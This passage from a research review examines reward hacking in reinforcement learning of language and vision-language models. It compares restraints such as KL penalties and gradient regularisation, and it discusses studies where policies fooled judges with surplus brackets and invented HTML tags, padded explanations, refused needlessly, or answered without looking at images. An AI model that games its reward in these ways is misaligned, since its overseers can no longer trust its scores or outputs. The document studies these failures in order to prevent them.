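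| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Reward training, no restraint | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| With gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule as the reward, the penalty lowered the 0.5B model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the 1.5B model's. With the judge as the reward, the 1.5B model collapsed without a penalty and reached 55.5% with one. The policies trained without a penalty had learned to raise their scores from the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The 0.5B figures are averages of three runs, but the large 1.5B difference is reported without a spread between runs.

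This fits the GLM team's decision to drop the penalty, since the team had put great effort into its verifiers and so had less to gain from the penalty. It also suggests that dropping the penalty was riskier for tasks scored by a model than for tasks scored by a rule.

### Avoiding steep peaks in the reward

Gradient regularisation, the last row of the table, does not tie the policy to its old behaviour. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits tend to sit on steep, narrow peaks of the reward. For example, one arrangement of brackets may fool the judge while a slightly different one does not. A good answer should keep its reward when its wording changes a little, so its peak should be broad and flat.

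The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the reward fastest, and its length measures how steep the reward is. Their method maximises

average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength. To estimate the effect of the second term, the software computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and divides the difference by the size of the move. In one of their setups this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small addition when generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds.

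The restraint also helped when the rule was accurate. On MATH, a harder set of problems, an unrestrained policy's accuracy on the most difficult fifth rose from 11.7% to 15.2% after 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. It kept its gains on the easiest fifth. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the most difficult fifth reached 16.2%. In a test with a learned reward model, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with gradient regularisation beat reference answers 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% under a KL penalty and 44.2% with no restraint. The judge, GPT-4.1 Nano, had also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, so it was not fully independent.

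The mathematical argument assumes that answers vary continuously, but text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method could make matters worse where a reward has broad, flat peaks in the wrong place. Semantic drift may often be a case of this kind. If the reward does not depend on the colour of a bar, it is flat between "blue" and "green", and gradient regularisation does not favour the correct word. The KL penalty would at least slightly favour the model's original word.

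Ackermann and colleagues also tried an intermediate method, which periodically replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy. On a summarisation task, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, though it made no real difference for one of the four models tested. They attribute the gain to flatter peaks, since weakening an ordinary penalty did not produce it.

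Their analysis also shows that such resets weaken the restraint. Two rounds with β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one round with β = 0.05, so in the chart example the exploit's share would rise from 13% after the first round to 96% after the second. If a word's meaning has shifted by the time of a reset, the shifted meaning becomes part of the new reference.

### Language drift as the price of reward

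Even a well-designed restraint might cost too much. Sullivan and Koller, in a preprint of October 2026 on text-only models, try to prove that language drift and reward are linked. They define the drift of a policy π as

LD(π) = average over prompts of KL( P ‖ π )

where P is a fixed distribution of what people would write, covering both reasoning and answer. The drift is large when the policy gives very little probability to things that people do write. Nobody can compute P, but the proofs only require that it exists.

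They assume a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, and that P, the training data and every trained model give each possible text some probability, however small. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A reinforcement run is any sequence of models whose average reward never falls, and a supervised run is any sequence whose fit to a fixed set of examples never gets worse. They prove three theorems:

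- A reinforcement run can drift without limit. A policy could move step by step towards writing the least human-like reasoning possible and then the right answer, and its reward would never fall.
- A supervised run cannot drift beyond some finite limit, because its examples include the reasoning and stay at a fixed distance from P.
- For any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher maximum reward.

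The theorem on reinforcement describes what the reward permits, and Sullivan and Koller state that reinforcement need not cause drift. The definition of a run also omits the fact that actual training moves in small steps from the model's own samples.

Whether the theorem on limits proves that readable reasoning must reduce performance depends heavily on the definition. Suppose people answer the rainfall question with "15" 90% of the time and "20" 10% of the time, and a policy reasons exactly as they do but makes fewer mistakes.

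| Policy's chance of answering "20" | Drift |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 |
| One in a million | 1.06 |
| One in a trillion | 2.44 |

The drift grows without limit as the policy becomes more reliable, even though every word keeps its meaning. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on a task people usually get wrong, a policy that kept human reasoning and corrected only the answers would have changed what the reasoning means. But a more reliable policy could instead write better reasoning in plain English, which would be rare among people but still readable.

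The usual KL penalty measures distance in the opposite direction, averaging over the policy's outputs. If the human distribution were the reference model, a policy that always answered "15" would be only 0.11 away from it. The theorem therefore does not show that a KL penalty must limit accuracy, and Sullivan and Koller did not test this experimentally.

### Drift on unfamiliar tasks

Their experiments address a different claim, that drift arises when a task requires behaviour the model did not already have. If the model can already solve the task, training only has to make its existing solutions more frequent. They trained three models on GSM8K, using either a variant of GRPO or worked solutions, with five runs of each. When measuring accuracy before training, they counted a response as correct if its first or last answer was right, because the untrained models tended to answer and then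 continue with new questions.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement | After supervised training | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

To measure legibility, they cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points and had three other language models guess the answer it was leading to, without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the policy's own answer, even if that answer was wrong. The last column sums the difference between the two kinds of training over the ten points, and a negative number means the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement.

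Reinforcement training made reasoning less legible than supervised training did in Llama and Gemma, which could barely do the task beforehand, but not in Qwen, which already could. The gaps remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. Llama and Gemma models from different reinforcement runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning than models from different supervised runs, which suggests that the reasoning drifted differently in each reinforcement run. In one example, a Llama model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it.

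These results are suggestive, but the only model for which the task was familiar was also larger and came from a different developer. Supervised training used tidy worked solutions, which would make any model's reasoning easier to follow. The comparison also does not establish how far either method moved a model from its starting point. A stronger test would train one model on both a familiar task and an unfamiliar one. For vision-language models, the unfamiliar task might involve a new kind of diagram, and the test would have to check whether the reasoning matches the picture as well as whether it is legible.

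### Preference pairs and mixed tasks

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes away the scorer that a policy could exploit. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Rearranged, that formula gives the reward of an answer as β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels the constant, which leaves a loss that needs only the policy, the reference model and a pair of answers:

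loss = −log σ( β × [ log π(better)/π_ref(better) − log π(worse)/π_ref(worse) ] )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Although the reference model is part of the loss, the policy can still move a long way. The loss falls whenever the gap between the two answers grows, even if the worse answer is already so improbable that the policy has nothing left to learn from it.

In *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues measured this movement with a 72-billion-parameter model and captions of photographs. After DPO on 10,000 easy examples, about 45% of the probability in the model's output distributions had shifted. The most likely token often had a probability above 80%, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.25.

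Their remedy multiplies the worse answer's part of the loss by a weight that approaches zero as that answer becomes improbable. It also adds an earlier stage of supervised training that discourages overconfidence. The weighted version moved about 15% of the probability, kept the confidence gap at 0.08 to 0.10, and scored 74.6% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. Plain DPO scored 71.1%, and the original model scored 70.2%.

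Preference pairs can target meaning more directly than a KL penalty. To make the pairs, GPT-4o wrote a slightly altered, worse version of each good caption, such as one with "two women" where the picture shows two men. Training on these pairs teaches the policy which word fits the picture, but only for the mistakes the pairs include.

Preference optimisation may also improve the model less. In the summarisation tests by Ackermann and colleagues, GRPO with a KL penalty beat DPO for all four models, by 0.5 to 16 percentage points.

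Another way to restrain a policy is to mix in other tasks, so that its old skills continue to earn reward. Results from the 2021 strategy game modestly support this idea, and Sarch and colleagues needed open-ended tasks in the mixture to keep their model able to chat. In chart training, adding some questions about the colours of bars would penalise a policy that had started calling blue bars green. But every added task needs a reward that is hard to exploit, as the GLM team's collapsed run shows.

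### Forgetting under reinforcement and supervised training

Reinforcement learning may need less outside restraint than the theorems imply. It reinforces answers that the model already produces, whereas supervised training pushes the model towards text that someone else wrote. Sullivan and Koller cite the RL's Razor hypothesis of Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which holds that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. The GLM team also found that reinforcement learning on one domain interfered less with other domains than supervised training did.

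*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* compares GRPO with supervised training on Qwen2.5-VL, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled pictures. GRPO consistently caused little forgetting, while supervised training could cause a great deal, especially at high learning rates, which also gave it better accuracy on the training task. In a spatial reasoning experiment with Qwen2-VL, the vision encoder from the GRPO model did about as well as the original, while the one from the supervised model did worse even after retraining.

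The choice of training examples may explain much of this advantage. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that GRPO learns nothing from a question when all rollouts fail, whereas supervised training learns from every example. They sampled eight answers per question, removed the questions with eight wrong answers, and ran supervised training on the rest. The model learned to name objects in ordinary ImageNet photographs, and two further tests used artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs. These are the results at 7 billion parameters.

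| Training | Ordinary photographs | Artistic renditions | Difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.3% | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| Supervised, all examples | 93.7% | 49.6% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 90.8% | 51.4% | 43.7% |
| Supervised, without the hardest examples | 91.4% | 55.9% | 44.6% |

Removing the hardest examples from supervised training preserved more accuracy on artistic renditions than switching to GRPO did. GRPO still lost about six points there, even with a KL penalty of 0.04. Its accuracy also dropped sharply partway through training, while the filtered supervised run stayed steady.

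Most of these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones, and this itself restrains the model. When Lu and colleagues trained all the weights of the 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO still led clearly on artistic renditions. It scored 50.6%, compared with 45.0% for supervised training on questions of medium difficulty, while ordinary supervised training fell to 35.0%. The choice of examples therefore explains part of GRPO's advantage, but probably not all of it.

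Naming an object tests whether one word still fits a picture, and in these experiments the reward or the training label checks that word. Sullivan and Koller measured reasoning that no reward checked, and found that reinforcement did worse than supervised training on the unfamiliar tasks. The two sets of results are compatible if reinforcement preserves the words that earn reward and lets the others change. Ye and colleagues' geometry runs fit this explanation, since accuracy on the rewarded problems rose while the model got worse at reading points from coordinate plots.

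## Where the views conflict: tests of which rewards models exploit

The proposals so far assume different answers to four questions. Researchers who would reward perception or consistency expect a reward with more checks to be harder to exploit, but GLM's collapsed run suggests that each added check can open a new loophole. Researchers also disagree about whether larger models will exploit rewards more or less, whether the training algorithm matters, and whether a policy that has learned to answer without using the image can unlearn this.

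Several groups have studied these questions by training models on rewards they knew to be faulty. Yao and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies with images. They trained Qwen3-VL at four sizes (2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters), varying the reward and the data, and separately tested different algorithms at the three smaller sizes.

### A choice between answering and refusing

Each item in their main task pairs an image with a request, and the policy should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. For example, given a photograph of a kitchen knife, the policy should answer a question about sharpening it but refuse one about getting it onto a plane.

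The models first went through supervised training, mostly on harmless requests, and then through GRPO on 649 requests with one of three rewards. All three give points for the decision:

| Request and response | Points in R1 | Points in R2 and R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, refused | +3 | +2 |
| Risky, answered | −3 | −2.5 |
| Harmless, refused | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless, answered | +1.5 | +1 |
| Ambiguous, refused | +2 | −0.2 |
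| Ambiguous, answered | +0.5 | +0.5 |

R1 consists of these points and a few small adjustments for form, including a deduction of 0.01 per word. R2 halves the points in its column, keeps the adjustments and adds

3 × √(share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response)

R3 adds two visual terms to R2. One is a bonus for naming things on a list of the image's contents, which averages about 19 entries. The other is a deduction for words that appear neither on that list nor in the reference answer. Both work by matching words, so nothing compares the response with the image itself during training.

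The oracle is Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model from the same family. It receives the image, the request and its risk label, a reference response and the policy's response, and classifies the policy's response as hacking or not. The *hacking rate* is the share of the trained policy's responses that the oracle classifies as hacking. The oracle's instructions describe generic answers, needless refusals, short stock refusals, excessive caution and output that merely looks safe. They don't mention invented visual details, so the rate probably measures over-refusal better than it measures false statements about the image.

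The *newly rewarded failure rate* is the hacking rate among only those requests where the training reward scores the trained policy's response above the response from before reinforcement training. For example, if 40 of 100 responses are hacking, the hacking rate is 40%. If the reward rose on 60 of those requests, and 30 of the 60 have hacking responses, the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%. In this case, the reward rose more often for hacking responses than for the others.

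Yao and colleagues found this pattern with R1 and R2 at both 2 and 32 billion parameters, and concluded that reinforcement training creates failures. But the measure doesn't distinguish new failures from old ones. If the earlier model refused a harmless request in 40 words and the trained one refuses it in 10, R1's reward is 0.3 higher for the same mistake.

The other comparison is better evidence of harm. The oracle scored the earlier and later responses side by side from 0 to 10, and the 2-billion-parameter model's average fell by 0.98 after training with R1.

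### Whether a richer reward is safer

These are the hacking rates on 320 test requests with clear labels:

| Parameters | R1 (decision only) | R2 (adds reference words) | R3 (adds keyword checks on the image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

R2 did better than R1 at every size, but R1 was a weak baseline because Yao and colleagues deliberately designed it to favour refusal. Answering a risky request scores 6 points less than refusing it, while refusing a harmless one scores only 3 points less than answering it. A policy that maximises its average reward should therefore refuse whenever the estimated chance of risk is above one in three. If answers are 150 words long and refusals are 10, the deduction for length lowers that threshold to about 18%.

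GRPO changes these incentives in a way the paper does not discuss. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so when the rollouts for one request differ only in whether they refuse, a gap of 3 points gives the same advantages as a gap of 6. When all eight rollouts answer a harmless request, their rewards differ by a few hundredths of a point, mainly because of length, and GRPO magnifies these differences into full-sized advantages for the shortest answers. R1 does not reward useful content, so some of the hacking may come from pressure to be brief rather than from the intended bias.

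R2 changed the points and added a reward for content at the same time, so we can't tell from its lead over R1 which change helped. A fairer simple reward would give 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one, with no deduction for length.

Comparing R2 with R3 is a cleaner test, because R3 keeps everything in R2. A policy can earn the visual bonus by listing objects. On the rainfall chart, it could mention the axis, the title and both bars without reading the height of either bar. The deduction also penalises true statements that use unlisted words, such as "couch" where both lists have "sofa". R3's hacking rate was higher than R2's at all four sizes, but the gaps were small, at 7 to 11 responses out of 320, and the paper reports only one result per setting. *Steering RL Training*, which compares measures against reward hacking in coding tasks, found that multiple random seeds are critical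 for judging how well a measure works.

On chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword checks with a model judge that looks at the image and rates the response as grounded, partly grounded or not grounded. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% with R2 to 8.5% with the judge. Since visual checks raised hacking in one case and lowered it in the other, the researchers conclude that whether such checks help depends on the verifier's reliability, not on the amount of information.

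The experiment cannot support such a strong claim, because the task changed along with the verifier. The paper reports no keyword checks on charts and no model judge on the answer-or-refuse task, so the difference could come from the charts. The two verifiers also differ in more than reliability, since only the keyword version penalises unlisted words and only the judge version exempts refusals from its visual check.

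The training judge on charts was Qwen3-VL-235B, which was also the oracle. The two roles had different instructions, but a misreading the model tends to make would earn reward during training and go unnoticed in evaluation. Some of the 1.5-point fall may come from the policy learning what this model accepts. Running both verifiers on both tasks, with people or a judge from another model family as the oracle, would separate these explanations. Yao and colleagues also recommend hard gates like PEARL's but did not test one.

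### Changing only the verifier

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues come closer to such a test in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), although their models handle only text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. For each question, a verifier checks the answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in each field. The runs differed only in which verifier they used.

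They compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and looked at the criteria that the verifier newly marked as met. The table gives the share of these new credits that all three panel judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rejected.

| Verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

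With the weak verifier, exploitation made up a growing share of what the policy learned. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, that policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score of the policy trained with the strong verifier kept rising. These results strongly support the view that reliability matters. The judges come from three different companies, which reduces the problem of a shared judge, but each setting had only one training run.

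The same experiment shows that a reliable verifier is not enough. After medical training with the strong verifier, judges who applied the criteria preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of questions. Without the criteria, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

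Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that one cause is how the criteria were weighted. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid, such as errors. A policy could therefore raise its reward by adding material, even if some of it was false. They did not test this explanation by changing the weights. A list of visual facts could have the same defect if it rewards each object the policy mentions and hardly penalises false additions.

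### Errors that favour the policy

Two verifiers can make the same number of mistakes but do different amounts of damage. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. In the task, rules allow or block a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool it would use and its level of authorisation. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can work out which features decided each case.

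A text model with 4 billion parameters had to explain the decisions. Its true score combined the share of cited features that mattered with the share of necessary features that it cited. Before reward training, it scored 0.731. Arunkumar and colleagues then trained it for 150 steps on the exact reward and on several damaged versions.

| What the training reward checks | Final training reward | True score |
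|---|---|---|
| Everything (exact reward, mean of two runs) | – | 0.871 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Whether the needed features are cited, ignoring surplus ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The second and third rewards ignore surplus features, and the policy learned to pad its explanations with them. In one case it cited eight features when three had determined the decision. The last reward did not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Before training, the researchers had measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The decision-only verifier did so 50% of the time, compared with 21% for the one that checked whether the features were enough and 13% for the one that ignored surplus features. Yet the decision-only verifier did the least harm of the three.

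The reward that checks only the decision had little effect because nearly every rollout stated the right decision. The rewards within a group were therefore equal, and 137 of the 150 steps had no effect. R1 also checks only the decision, but it deducts for length, so the rewards within a group differ and training continues.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a verifier does the most harm when it gives too much credit for something the policy can easily do. R3's bonus for naming objects fits that description. When the researchers repeated their experiment with other software, models and settings, the verifier that checked whether the cited features were enough did harm in all ten runs, but the amount of harm varied and they could not explain why. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison with images, where an exact reward would require computer-generated scenes.

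A verifier that looks safe with one starting model can fail with another, because the outcome also depends on the policy's existing behavior. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a verifier accepted both correct answers and exploits. When the initial hacked share was 0.1, acceptance and correctness rose together throughout the recorded period. At 0.3, correctness rose and later fell, and at 0.5 it fell from the start.

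### Ambiguous requests

Yao and colleagues repeated their main experiment with ambiguous requests added to both the training data and the test. The hacking rate rose in every case they report:

| Reward and size | Clear requests only | With ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|
| R1, 2 billion | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| R1, 4 billion | 33.2% | 39.3% |
| R2, 2 billion | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| R2, 4 billion | 16.6% | 19.9% |
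| R2, 8 billion | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| R2, 32 billion | 11.9% | 15.8% |
| R3, 2 billion | 27.7% | 36.7% |

They attribute the hacking to the rewards, not to the difficulty of the requests. For R1, this follows partly from how the reward is defined. R1 gives 2 points for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it, while the reference response answers and adds a short safety note. A policy that follows R1 will therefore refuse where the reference answers, which counts as hacking under the oracle's instructions.

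R2 gives a higher reward for answering ambiguous requests than for refusing them, yet its hacking rate still rose by three to five points. Difficulty could still explain the rise, since ambiguous requests made up 182 of the 512 items in the larger test and a policy may do worse on them whatever it trained on. Running both tests on policies from both kinds of training would show whether ambiguous training data also worsens behaviour on clear requests. That would matter to developers because they can exclude ambiguous requests from training but can't stop users from making them.

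### Whether larger models cure the problem

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable, because a stronger policy is better at finding answers that a simplified reward overrates. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, however, hacking rates fell from 2 to 32 billion parameters, by more than half with R1 and R2 and by nearly half with R3.

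A lower rate after training doesn't mean that training did less harm, since a larger model may have started with fewer bad responses. The side-by-side scores compare each model with its own earlier version, and they improved less:

| Parameters | R2: average change in score | R2: responses that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | +0.01 | 41.7% |
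| 32 billion | +0.22 | 26.4% |

The average shows no steady trend, and even the largest model gave a worse response than before to about a quarter of the requests. With R1, the 32-billion-parameter model's average fell by 0.64 and 54.9% of its responses got worse. Increasing model size reduced the damage from the biased reward but did not reverse it, whereas switching to R2 made the average change positive at all four sizes.

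Mahmoud and colleagues found no benefit from size by their measure. With the weak verifier on medical questions, the share of new credits that the panel rejected started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The two findings could both hold, because larger models may make fewer needless refusals from the start and still exploit a verifier's mistakes at the same rate once they have learned what it will accept.

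A larger policy can also ignore the image and earn more reward from the text alone, because its language model is more capable. In geometry experiments by Ye and colleagues, training on grey canvases recovered a larger share of the usual gain at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion.

None of these experiments uses a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and all three use Qwen models as policies. A decisive test would train models from several families, at widely spaced sizes, on the same faulty reward. It would measure how often each model failed before training, then compare the models after they had reached the same reward, since larger models may also learn faster.

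### How much the algorithm matters

Yao and colleagues compared algorithms using a reward that ignores both the image and the request. One exact refusal sentence scores 5 points, any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot" scores 1, and everything else scores −1. Responses over 15 words lose further points. The policy can maximise this reward by answering every request with that refusal sentence.

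They compared GRPO with two related methods. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DAPO, a modification of GRPO, normally gives each token equal weight, sets separate limits on increases and decreases in probability, and replaces groups whose rewards are all equal.

| Algorithm | Hacking rate, 2 to 8 billion parameters |
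|---|---|
| GRPO | 48% to 53% |
| RLOO | 67% to 68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2 billion, 48.5% at 4 billion, 45.5% at 8 billion |

Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable, and explain its lead by the division by the standard deviation, which dilutes extreme rewards. The arithmetic supports this for their reward but not for an ordinary verifier. Suppose one rollout in eight finds the exploit:

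| Rewards in the group | Exploit's advantage, GRPO | Exploit's advantage, RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| One 5 and seven −1 (their test) | +2.65 | +6 |
| One 1 and seven 0 (an ordinary verifier) | +2.65 | +1 |

When one response in a group of eight wins, GRPO gives it the same advantage regardless of the reward gap. That advantage is less than half of RLOO's when the gap is 6 points, but more than twice RLOO's when the gap is 1. Most optimisers rescale their updates, which removes part of this difference but doesn't change the balance between the advantage and the KL penalty. The ranking could therefore reverse with rewards of 0 and 1.

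The RLOO runs also included the KL penalty in each rollout's reward, which was not a setting for GRPO. Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's improvement with size to its separate clipping limits, but they list a single clipping value of 0.2. GRPO also learned this reward most slowly at 2 billion parameters. Since a model can score well on this reward only by exploiting it, a slower learner will look more robust after the same amount of training.

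*STAR-GRPO* (2026) treats GRPO's comparison of rollouts within a group as a weakness, because one undeserved reward changes the advantages of all the others. If four rollouts get 1, 1, 0 and 0, the two correct rollouts each have an advantage of +1. If the verifier wrongly gives 5 to one of the failures, the correct rollouts' advantages drop to −0.39, and training discourages those answers. RLOO has the same problem, since it also compares rollouts with each other.

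Two text-only comparisons favour DAPO over GRPO. In *ProRetrieval* (2026), models with 4 billion parameters learned to write search programs for an online shop. Scores peaked at about 0.81 with both algorithms. DAPO's score then stayed stable, but GRPO's declined after step 550 and had dropped sharply by step 1,200 as the policy found programs that exploited the reward. Both algorithms remained stable on a second task, searching email. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that GRPO with a weak KL penalty drifted towards short answers, sometimes without any reasoning. It attributes this to GRPO averaging over each answer first, which gives each token in a short answer more weight.

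Changing the algorithm does not remove the loophole. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a task with a loophole, and the signs of hacking rose in the same way under RLOO and GRPO. The algorithm seems to affect how soon a policy exploits a reward and how long training stays stable, but so far the rankings of algorithms depend on the task, the scale of the reward and the length of the run. Repeating the comparison with rewards of 0 and 1, the same KL penalty and several seeds would show whether any ranking is consistent.

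### Whether a policy can unlearn a visual shortcut

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on questions about videos to see when a shortcut forms and whether more training can reverse it. The test had 640 five-option questions about the order of events. The model answered each one twice, once with the original video and once with its frames shuffled. The *visual-hacking score* is the share of answers that stayed the same, so a higher score suggests that the model relied less on the order of the frames.

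With an ordinary reward for correct answers, the score stayed between 75% and 78% until about step 16, then climbed to around 91% by step 24. A second run with a different seed followed nearly the same curve. The change was abrupt, but the model was already giving the same answer to three quarters of the questions before the rise began.

Xu then added a penalty to the reward:

reward = 0.9 × correct + 0.1 × format − λ × (correct, and unchanged when the frames are shuffled)

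Each term in brackets or named on the right is 1 if true and 0 if not, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Xu compared λ values of 0, 1 and 2. The table gives levels from late in each run, and the last column is calculated by subtraction.

| λ | Unchanged answers | Correct | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
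| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

At penalty strength 1, the shortcut formed and then partly reversed. The score rose to about 89%, almost as high as without a penalty, then fell to 67%. At strength 2, the penalty took effect earlier, but the score fluctuated more.

Xu attributes the loss of accuracy mainly to the removal of answers that the model had guessed, but the reward formula may be another cause. At strength 1, a correct answer that the model still gives when the frames are shuffled earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The reward therefore favours a wrong answer on any question that the model can answer from the frames in any order, even if the model looked at them carefully. From strength 0 to strength 2, correct answers that depended on frame order rose by 13 points, and other correct answers fell by 40 points.

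The policy could also exploit the penalty by giving the right answer to the original video and a different answer whenever the frames look shuffled. The test would not detect this, because it shuffles frames the same way the penalty does. A fall in the score is therefore weak evidence that the model is again basing its answers on the video.

To test whether timing matters, Xu took the run without a penalty, switched on a penalty of strength 1 at three points, and trained for 50 more steps. The score ended at 60% when the penalty started before the sharp rise, 74% to 78% when it started during the rise, and 78% to 88% when it started afterwards. Early intervention worked better. The late run began about 15 points higher, but the early run also fell further, by 15 to 18 points compared with roughly 3 to 13.

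These results are evidence that a shortcut becomes harder to remove, but they don't show that it becomes permanent. In the run with the penalty on from the start, the shortcut partly reversed within 150 steps, while the late intervention lasted only 50. A longer late intervention would show whether duration alone explains the difference. The test also needs videos edited to change the right answer, so that the model has to find the new answer rather than just give a different one. Xu describes the work as a case study of one model and one penalty.

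### Questions that require the image

Ye and colleagues built training questions of that kind using still pictures and did not change the reward. One picture shows eight labelled points on a grid, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. In a second version of the picture, that point has moved sideways, and the answer changes from −1 to 6. The question is the same both times, so a model cannot work out the answer from the text alone.

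A 7-billion-parameter model trained on scenes with 8 and 12 points improved on test scenes with 20, from 42.5% accuracy to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. When grey canvases replaced the training pictures, accuracy showed essentially no gain in any of four seeds. When the prompt also contained a caption from which the model could read the answer, the training reward was as high as usual, but the gain after 30 steps fell from about 32 percentage points to 12. Being able to get the answer from the text prevented most of the visual learning, even though the picture was still there.

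This is strong evidence against the assumption that better visual perception requires a richer reward. It also explains why models can often use the shortcut on ordinary training data. In *Thinking with Deltas* (2026), a policy kept nearly 94% of its performance when given blank images or none. Ye and colleagues tested two untrained models on open-ended questions from ViRL39K, the collection used to train PEARL. Without the images, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy and InternVL3-9B about half. Both scored zero without images on a coordinate task built like the one above.

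Developers don't have to replace all their data. When trained on one third new questions and two thirds ordinary ones, the 7-billion-parameter model achieved over 80% of the full gain on 20-point scenes and matched the untrained model on ordinary questions (51.9% against 50.9%). Training only on the new questions lowered the score on ordinary questions to 41.9%. These results come from a single run per mixture. Coordinate plots are also far simpler than photographs, in which it is hard to change one fact and be sure that nothing else gives the answer away.

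Their experiments began with models that had not yet learned a shortcut from reward training, so they test how to prevent shortcuts more than how to undo them. The 3-billion-parameter models that lost some of their ability to read points after 400 steps on geometry would be good models for testing a cure. If brief training on the new questions restored that ability, and it lasted after a return to ordinary questions, the damage would be reversible in at least one case.
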